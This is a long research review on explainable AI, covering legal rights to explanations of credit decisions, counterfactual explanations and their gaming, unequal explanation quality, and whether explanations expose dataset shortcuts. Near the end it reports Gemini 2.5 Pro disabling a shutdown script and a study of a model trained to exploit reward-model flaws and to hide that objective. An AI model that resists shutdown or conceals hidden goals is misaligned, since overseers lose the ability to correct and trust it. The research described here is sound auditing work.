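Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

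In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR did not create a binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage without legal force, and they read Article 15 as requiring only a general overview.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision system works and of its result. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The main purpose of this right is to let people use their rights under Article 22, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for a decision.

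The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court added that it may be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

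Credit agencies can't avoid these duties just because another company makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling by the same court that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, but the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access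 to essential services now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

It is less clear whether Article 86 has also been postponed. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its own start date seems unchanged. But Section 1 defines which systems count as high-risk, so a lender could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until that section applies.

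In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns this duty.

One of the changes does limit what applicants can do with the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. A woman may still learn that a lender refused her because of a career break, but she can no longer object under Regulation B merely because that criterion excludes more women than men. The consumer-law group NCLC, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation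 B*, also expects the new rule to severely weaken the bureau's enforcement of fair lending.

### One refused loan

The credit model from earlier gives each applicant a score of 20 + (income in thousands of pounds) − 5 × (missed payments). If the lender approves only applicants who score at least 50, it refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and has four missed payments on file, because they score 30.

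A notice of the American kind might give two reasons: too many missed payments and too little income. This tells the applicant which records to check, but not how much would have to change. Nor do the SHAP scores of −15 and −10, which compare the applicant with the average and not with the cut-off. Counterfactual explanations do give the amounts:

| What would have to be different | Score |
|---|---|
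| Income of £50,000 | 20 + 50 − 20 = 50 |
| No missed payments | 20 + 30 − 0 = 50 |
| Income of £40,000 and two missed payments | 20 + 40 − 10 = 50 |

Which of these is the smallest change depends on how one compares pounds with missed payments. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice open.

The applicant's best hope is that the file contains a mistake. If all four missed payments belong to someone else, correcting the record raises the score to 50, and the lender should approve the loan. If only two are wrong, the score rises to 40, which isn't enough.

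If the record is correct, the applicant can still contest the decision, perhaps because the missed payments all date from a stay in hospital. Under Article 22, a person at the lender may then have to look at the case. The counterfactual is less useful here because it doesn't give the lender's justification for counting missed payments. Vredenburgh thinks people need that kind of explanation to hold decision-makers to account.

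The remaining option is to change something and apply again. Few people can raise their income from £30,000 to £50,000, but if the lender counts only recent missed payments, the applicant could pay on time and wait for the old ones to stop counting. That plan could fail if the lender changes the model or raises the cut-off to 55 in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a certain period. They also concede that one change can cause others. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job, for example, might lose points for long service.

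This model is a straight line, so the calculation is easy. With a more complicated model, someone who extrapolates from a local approximation such as LIME's can get a badly wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a curved function where a person wants a score of −10. Following the slope at the starting point leads to a value where the score is 91.5. A counterfactual gives a value that produces the desired score, because the method checks it against the function itself.

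### Changing the score without changing the risk

A counterfactual can be correct about the model and still be bad advice. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers. Half had steady budgets, and 4% of them defaulted, while 16% of the other half did. The lender can't observe budgets, but everyone with a steady budget had a savings account and nobody else did. Its model therefore predicts a 4% risk of default for people with an account and 16% for people without one, and the lender approves anyone below 5%.

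The lender can truthfully tell a refused applicant, "You would have got the loan if you had had a savings account." If the applicant then opens one, the predicted risk of default falls to 4% and the lender grants the loan. But the applicant's budget is no steadier than before, so the real risk is still 16%.

Other people may also suffer. If 100 applicants do this, the lender will expect four defaults and get about 16. Once the lender adds these applicants to its records, the default rate among people with accounts will be (20 + 16)/600, or 6%. A model retrained on those records would refuse everyone with an account, including people with steady budgets.

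The counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues propose describe what the model depends on and require no knowledge of causes. Vredenburgh wants people to learn what generally causes borrowers to repay, partly because this encourages them to become more reliable instead of gaming the score. But an applicant who followed that advice and kept a steady budget would still be refused until they opened an account. Vredenburgh's proposal therefore includes the lender's rules as well as the causes. Finding the causes takes social science, as Vredenburgh acknowledges, whereas a lender can produce a counterfactual by running its model again.

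### Worse explanations for some groups

Explanations may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often simple explanatory models agreed with the models they were meant to explain, using four datasets covering incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants.

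The largest gaps appeared in LIME's explanations of neural networks. For law students, agreement in the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. In the income data, agreement differed by 20.6 points between men and women. But the gaps were below 2.5 points for patients and defendants, and for all four datasets when the model being explained was a logistic regression.

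Such a gap matters to people who receive reasons. Suppose the explanatory model matches 95% of a lender's refusals in one group and 75% in another. Out of every 100 people refused in each group, 5 in the first and 25 in the second will get reasons drawn from a model that would have approved them.

SHAP showed no gaps when it used every feature, but it did when the researchers limited it to fewer. A notice that lists only a few reasons must also leave features out. For neural networks, the gaps narrowed but did not close on three of the four datasets when the researchers gave extra weight to cases that LIME's simple models got wrong.

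Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who used such explanations, and estimated that unequal accuracy could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. This is weak evidence of harm, because they based the officer's reactions on experiments with a different task.

Minority groups did not always receive the lowest-quality explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites other research that found systematically lower-quality explanations for minorities, so the pattern may depend on the data and the method.

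The survey also covers explanations that are accurate for everyone but harder for some people to act on. Suppose a lender approves half of each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity. Under the credit model above, a refused applicant who missed the cut-off by 5 points needs another £5,000 of income, and one who missed it by 15 needs another £15,000. If most of the near misses are in one group, the other group's explanations are just as accurate but much harder to act on. That difference is fairly easy to measure, but according to the survey, no existing measure captures whether different groups understand their explanations equally well.

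### Getting a decision corrected

CK's case shows how little a right to an explanation may achieve by itself. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company went to court, which ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the law. The company still gave CK no further information, and the City Council of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had already received enough. CK challenged that decision in another Austrian court, which led to the 2025 judgment. More than five years after CK's first victory, the Austrian court still had to decide what the company must tell her. If she wins, she will get an explanation, but not necessarily a phone contract.

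The information CK received seems to have been misleading, since it suggested that her credit standing was very good. A court-appointed expert thought CK would need a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year to check what the company told her. An applicant who receives only a single explanation has no such list to compare it with.

One case can't show how often explanations lead to corrections or successful appeals. Lenders could find out by randomly giving some refused applicants the usual notice, others a notice with counterfactuals, and others the same notice plus free expert help. Researchers would count the errors corrected, appeals won and loans later approved in each group. They would also have to check a random sample of files, because a low number of corrections could mean that there were few errors or that people missed them. They would then follow the applicants who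 changed something and got a loan. If these borrowers defaulted much more often than the model predicted, they would have learned from the explanations how to raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers.

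## Do explanations reveal bias in the training data?

A refused applicant can at best get one file corrected. A fault in the records that a lender used for training can distort every decision, and only the developers are in a position to find it. Whether explanations help them depends on the kind of fault:

| Fault | Example | What an explanation of the model could show |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Horse photographs often carry a copyright tag and other photographs don't | The model relies on the tag |
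| Missing group | A skin-cancer dataset contains hardly any dark skin | Very little, since the model has learned almost nothing about dark skin |
| Prejudiced labels | Managers rated women lower for the same work | The model relies on gender or a proxy, but not that the ratings were unfair |
| Badly chosen target | Health software predicts costs in place of needs | The model relies on things that predict costs, as its makers intended |

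Explanations are best at revealing spurious correlations, because the model uses the misleading feature and a person may recognise that it is irrelevant to the task.

An explanation may indirectly reveal that a group is missing from the training data. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of the leatherback sea turtle photographs in ImageNet, a large public image dataset, show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. An explanation might show that a classifier relies on sand, but someone would still have to infer that turtles in the sea are underrepresented. Counting the photographs shows the gap directly.

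An explanation can describe a model correctly without showing whether its training labels are prejudiced. Suppose a manager rates two engineers whose files differ only in gender, giving the man 4 out of 5 and the woman 3. A model that predicts these ratings perfectly will also rate the woman one point lower, and an explanation will attribute the difference to gender. The explanation would be the same if the woman's work had been worse in some way that the files don't record. Telling the two cases apart requires a separate measure of the work.

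Most of the research concerns spurious correlations, so the evidence below says little about the other three faults.

### How people found the best-known faults

In the most famous example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, so they knew its fault in advance. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

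"Why Should I Trust You?" showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. There was no control group, and nearly half the students had mentioned this cue before seeing any explanations, so some of the others might have noticed it on a second look anyway.

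Explanations revealed a real bias in the horse photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images for comparing classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a deep network and an older kind of classifier, both of which scored very well on horses. They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through a model. The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, but the older classifier's marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

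Such tags were distinctive of horse photographs, so the tag was spuriously correlated with the label rather than a suppressor variable. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier became much less confident that the photograph showed a horse, while the network's confidence hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this reliance on a spurious cue the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.

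Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar ones. For the older classifier's horses it produced four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright photographs, and tags on wide ones. For the deep network's aeroplanes it produced a group in which the heatmaps marked the edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so software pads the margins, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding, and its output changed a lot when the researchers altered it. They had earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. This is probably the best case of explanations exposing a fault that nobody suspected, although a person still had to work out what the marked edges meant.

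During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported accurate systems for detecting the disease in chest X-rays. The first warning of a problem came from testing models on X-rays from a new source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models similar to the reported systems on similar data. Their 408 positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on held-back X-rays from these sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

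The researchers then used saliency maps to find out why. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. To check, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. This changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

The explanations also helped show whether the models relied on patient positioning, which testing on the Spanish X-rays alone could not settle. Positive and negative patients tended to be positioned differently in both datasets, so a model that relied on positioning could keep part of its score on the Spanish X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease, and that testing in new hospitals is not enough to rule out shortcuts.

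A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can look for it without explaining a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each check for one property, such as how sharp an X-ray is. If one of these classifiers can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

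### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a general model that someone else trained on a vast number of images without labels for their task, and such models can already have learned shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier on top of a medical model of this kind. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It made no mistakes on X-rays from the American hospital, but among the images collected online, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the people who didn't have it.

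One explanation method shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. For pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, these were often the text printed on both images. Comparing error rates by source would also have exposed this reliance on text, but only to someone who knew the sources, which the explanations didn't require. There was already some reason to suspect the problem, because DeGrave and colleagues had reported misleading annotations in images of this kind.

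Kauffmann and colleagues found similar shortcuts in other models trained without labels:

- CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, treated garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner of the photographs. Its accuracy on eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every picture.
- Two other models responded to the people in photographs of fish and not to the fish. On photographs that all contained people, their accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and from 83.1% to 75.6%.
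- A model for spotting factory defects relied partly on fine-grained noise in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of resizing the photographs, the noise disappeared, and the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported the same problem in every detector it studied, with each relying on the wrong cues at least some of the time.

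Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. For example, the two models that ignored the fish had learned by matching different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the photograph is usually enough to match the crops. A heatmap that exposes a bad cue therefore doesn't show that the data are at fault, and cleaning the dataset may not fix the problem.

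### Planted tags, stripes and blur

These successes are cases that researchers chose to publish, so they don't show how often explanations miss a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately introducing faults. They used hand X-rays labelled with one of five age groups, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. In each dataset, they altered the training images of a single class by adding a hospital's tag or a striped pattern, or by blurring the background.

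They then checked whether the models had learned to rely on the signal. They added the signal to images that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the model switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

They used three main measures for saliency maps and other feature attributions, each based on a score for how similar two images look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

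- *Known signal:* how closely the faulty model's map of an image with the signal matches an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- *Unknown signal:* how similar the faulty and sound models' maps are for images without the signal. A high score is bad, because someone who doesn't know what to look for would see nothing odd.
- *False alarm:* how similar the two models' maps are for images with the signal. A high score is bad, because the sound model would look faulty.

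The ranges for four gradient-based methods on the hand X-rays were:

| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown signal (low is good) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

People who know about the tag can use the maps to confirm that a model relies on it, but the maps help little with blur, even when people know about it. The maps also tend to mark the tag when the model doesn't use it. The sound model's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map for the faulty model. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, marked a known tag best and scored highest on the other two measures.

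Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. The scores in the middle row support this less clearly than the others. For three of the four methods, the tag score was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the faulty model's maps did look different from a sound model's. But a developer usually has no second model for comparison, and two sound models may also produce different maps, so a difference alone is not a sign of a fault.

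Concept-based explanations gave fewer false alarms. TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a user-supplied concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, they couldn't distinguish the faulty model from the sound one. A program that generates candidate concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

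Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to look at a dog-breed classifier and rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using it. About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation as well. The median ratings were:

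| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group conclusively rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the people who saw TCAV scores did so with one. This is strong evidence against relying on such explanations to catch unknown faults. Still, among people without a warning, saliency maps and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, a difference that might lead a careful team to investigate further. Influential training examples made people equally doubtful about both models.

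### A classifier in place of a person

A paper published later in 2022 seems to contradict these results. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether explanations contain any information about a fault, whether or not a person could see it. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two datasets of computer-drawn shapes. For each of these signals they trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones. They gave a separate classifier the explanations from 70 models of each kind, labelled "faulty" or "sound", and then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier's accuracy was:

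| Explanation | Flat shapes: square, stripe, noise | 3D shapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 80%, 83%, 72% | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| Influential training examples | 89%, 88%, 80% | 68%, 87%, 70% |
| Concepts | 72%, 71%, 74% | 60%, 72%, 57% |

On the 3D shapes, heatmaps revealed which models were faulty even for images without the signal, from a class that had never carried it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person. They suggest that learning a shortcut also changes how a model processes unrelated images.

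The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar explanations look and how people interpreted them. By the same similarity measure, the second paper's heatmaps for faulty and sound models were also very alike (0.83 for the square on 3D shapes), yet the classifier told them apart every time. A classifier that has seen thousands of examples can easily detect small, regular differences that a person can't see.

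The classifier also learned from 140 models whose condition the researchers already knew, and all the faulty ones had the same fault. A developer wouldn't have such a collection, because anyone who could assemble one would already know the fault. The experiment shows that the information exists, at least for simple shapes, but not that anyone could use it to find a new kind of fault. A better test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares or stripes and see whether it recognises models that rely on noise.

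### From an output back to the training data

Training-data attribution seems well suited to finding faulty data, because its explanations consist of training examples. The usual method estimates how the error on one case would change if a given training example had counted slightly more. It works like this:

1. Choose the case to explain, and calculate how its error would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. This is the gradient for that case.
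2. Calculate the same gradient for every training example.
3. Use the curvature of the total training error to work out how far the parameters would move if a given example counted more.
4. Combine the results into one score per example, and rank the examples.

Adebayo and colleagues give the formula for the score of training example *xᵢ* on test case *xₜ*:

$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

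Here ℓ is the error, the two ∇ terms are the gradients with respect to the parameters *θ*, and *H* is the curvature.

Suppose a model predicts that every flat in a street will sell for the average of four past sales, three at £100,000 and one at £180,000. Its only parameter is that average, £120,000. The next flat sells for £100,000. If the error is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual prices, in thousands of pounds, the gradient for this flat is 120 − 100 = 20, and *H* is 1. The expensive flat has a gradient of 120 − 180 = −60, so its score is −20 × −60 = 1,200. Each cheap flat has a gradient of 20, so its score is −20 × 20 = −400. A positive score means that the example increased the error, so the error on the new flat comes from the expensive one.

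The score only approximates the effect of deleting the example. Each flat has a quarter of the weight, so the formula implies that deleting the expensive one would reduce the error by 1,200/4 = 300. Deleting it actually reduces the error from 200 to zero.

For a deep network, *H* has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it far too large to calculate directly. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained a simpler model to imitate each network and calculated the scores for the simpler model. This method is open to Rudin's objection that an imitation is sometimes wrong about the original. Adebayo and colleagues also cite research that found that influence scores for deep networks are fragile.

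To find the hospital tag this way, a developer would have to pick an X-ray that has the tag, look at the highest-ranked training examples, and notice that they have it too. If the developer picks an X-ray without the tag, nothing will look wrong. One common check measures the share of top-ranked examples that belong to the same class as the test case, but it is misleading because this share went up when the model was faulty.

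With language models, it is easier to choose which output to explain when users have already complained about an answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) presents a method for tracing harmful, stereotyped or false answers back to training examples by comparing gradients of the model's internal representations. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied when a small Llama model refuses a request. They approximated its refusals with a weighted sum of internal features, then estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples had shifted that sum.

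Some of the best results concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly in unrelated situations. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that a small part of the training data caused a disproportionate share of the bad behaviour, and that removing those examples changed the model in predictable ways. Ordinary influence scores, which trace a single answer, often favoured examples with similar wording. Tracing a concept inside the model instead found examples closer in meaning. Removing the examples and measuring the result gives better evidence than a plausible-looking list, but the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to trace.

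### Tools that describe the data

Other recent tools look for patterns in a dataset before anyone has seen a model misbehave. Several use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite another model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to correspond to something a person can name, such as dogs or formal language. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) acknowledges that these networks have often disappointed researchers who wanted to detect or remove a concept chosen in advance, but argues that they are much more useful for finding concepts nobody had listed.

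Choi and Lim's ConceptScope looks for bias in image datasets. For each concept in a class of photographs, the software covers the part of the picture that shows the concept and measures how much harder the class becomes to recognise. It then tests how recognisable the class is from that part alone. A turtle's shell matters a great deal in these tests and sand matters less, so if sand is unusually common in turtle photographs, the software lists it as a bias.

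Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on three datasets with known biases, checking whether the ten images it linked most strongly to each bias really contained it. On the two easier datasets, all of them did, as with the best earlier methods. On the hardest, 73% to 74% did, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. They also found unannotated associations in public datasets, such as bridegrooms with East Asian settings and ice rinks with New York. These associations describe the photographs, and a classifier may or may not rely on them. ConceptScope may also miss some biases, because it uses CLIP to judge which parts of a picture matter. If CLIP itself recognises a garbage truck by its logo, ConceptScope could count the logo as part of the truck rather than as a bias.

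Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a similar tool for text. It labels each document with about 61,000 features and looks for pairs of features with unrelated meanings that occur together unusually often. The researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The tool recovered the combinations. A language model given the same texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed with the order of the texts.

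They then searched 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open language model. Lists and mathematical notation in the questions were correlated with the feature "hope" in the answers. The researchers read those examples and found that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". When they tested Tulu-3 on new questions, it also used the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for questions about programming. A language model asked to look for correlations in the same data did not find this one.

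This is a good example of finding an unsuspected fault in data and then confirming it in the model, though the fault was harmless. Tulu-3's developers also knew about it, since they had told the model that generated the examples to use the phrase. The tool's list of features may have gaps where they matter most, because the company that supplied the autoencoder had removed many features for harmful content. Even so, the researchers found that offensive language in a collection of internet comments was correlated with mentions of race, gender and religion. Someone would have to read the comments to learn whether the people who labelled them were prejudiced.

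The same method can compare models by their answers. Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 points out ambiguities in a question more often than nine other models. They also found that a model that developers had retrained to handle images sometimes added stray words such as "nobody" to its answers. A developer could use such differences as clues to what changed in the training data.

### Suspected and unsuspected faults

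Explanations are fairly good at confirming a suspicion about something visible. A developer who suspects that a model relies on the hospital tag can explain its predictions for X-rays that have the tag, then remove the tag to see whether the predictions change. Removing the tag is the more reliable test, and it doesn't require an explanation. Explanations would therefore be most useful when nobody has a suspicion yet, but that is also where they did worst in the controlled experiments. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a related problem with methods for repairing models, which typically assume that somebody has already identified the misleading feature.

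Some new tools are designed to suggest possible biases and then test for them. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each with a rule that a computer can check on any text. Another language model later edits texts to help test whether a classifier depends on the pattern.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) comes closest to a fair test of whether explanations can reveal unknown faults. It describes software that looks for sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations. The researchers planted five spurious correlations, and the classifiers learned four of them. The software clearly identified three but described the fourth, wind, too vaguely, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms about classifiers that had learned no shortcut. These results are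 promising, but three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

A larger trial could follow the design proposed earlier for discrimination audits, but with faults planted in the training data. These would include tags, but also hard-to-see signals, missing groups and prejudiced labels. Every auditor would get the model and the training data. A random third would also get explanations of the model, and another third would get tools that describe the data. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 50% one would require about 93 audits in each group.

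Faults planted in a model to test explanation tools may be easier to find than natural ones, so hospitals could also test the tools on real models. Before a hospital tries an X-ray model at a new site, two groups of auditors, one with the tools and one without, would each publish a list of the cues they think the model wrongly relies on. The hospital would then alter the listed cues in some images and randomly chosen features in others. If altering cues that only the first group listed changed the diagnoses much more often than altering random features, the tools would have revealed a problem that the other auditors missed.

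## Can explanations confirm that a system works as intended?

Suppose the auditors of the hospital's X-ray model have every available tool and still can't name a misleading cue. Whether this shows that the model is sound depends on how reliably the auditors find faults and on what the hospital means by "sound".

### Three claims

An audit can support claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
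|---|---|
| The model has a fault | One confirmed example |
| The model doesn't have a particular fault | A search that would almost certainly have found it |
| The model does what its makers intended | A statement of the intention, and good reason to rule out every fault that matters, including those nobody has thought of |

Even an unreliable explanation method can find a fault. If the model uses only one in ten of the cues the method suggests, the auditors can test all ten by altering the X-rays and keep the one that changes the diagnosis. But the method can't show that a fault is absent unless the auditors know how often it misses faults of that kind.

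All three claims are easy to check for a very small model. The lender's scoring table from the first section has only eight combinations of entries. Income and time in the job add at most 4 points, a missed payment subtracts 3, and approval requires 2 points, so the table never approves anyone who missed a payment in the past year. The table works as intended if the lender wanted to exclude these people, but it is faulty if the lender meant a missed payment to count against applicants without ruling them out.

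The table can't show which of these the lender meant, and a lender who decides after seeing the result can call almost any table correct. The makers therefore have to state their intention before they see the result. The pneumonia model was ambiguous in the same way, because it was correct for an insurer's purposes but could endanger patients if a doctor relied on it.

Unclear intentions also cause problems with language models. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even after they had asked it to allow the shutdown. The model was working through maths problems in a computer terminal, and the researchers had warned it that the system would shut down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparently dangerous fault came from confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the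 researchers stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

### Scrambled networks

An explanation isn't evidence that a model hasn't learned something if the explanation would look the same either way. Martens and colleagues give the example of a refusal that cites an applicant's "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that such explanations create a false sense of understanding, and want researchers to validate explanations as rigorously as models.

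Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018):

1. Take a trained image classifier and make a saliency map for one picture.
2. Replace the parameters in the network's last layer with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer before it, and so on back to the first layer.
4. Compare the maps.

Once every layer is scrambled, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed. When the researchers scrambled the later layers, maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation barely did. They also noted that some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all. A method that outlines conspicuous shapes will outline a tag whether or not the model uses it, which may be why guided backpropagation marked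 a planted hospital tag so well in the later X-ray experiments but was poor at separating faulty models from sound ones.

Other researchers disputed how much the check proves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that some of the results came from the choice of pictures. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, maps for very different models may all mark that object. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues reported two more problems. Strong signals from the early layers tend to stay influential after the later layers become random, so there is a limit to how much even a good map should change. Uninformative maps, such as random noise, do very well on the check because they change every time.

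In *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the check with new versions. One averages out noise before comparing maps. Another scrambles the whole network at once and measures whether the explanation becomes more complex, as it should if the network no longer responds to anything in particular. The check can still raise doubts about a method, but a method that passes may miss faults.

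### A model with a hidden aim

Researchers can measure how often auditors miss a fault only if they know the fault is there. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the exercise that Amodei found encouraging, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted one in a language model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, software that scores answers. The researchers gave their model invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It then exploited others that had appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal its objective of exploiting these flaws.

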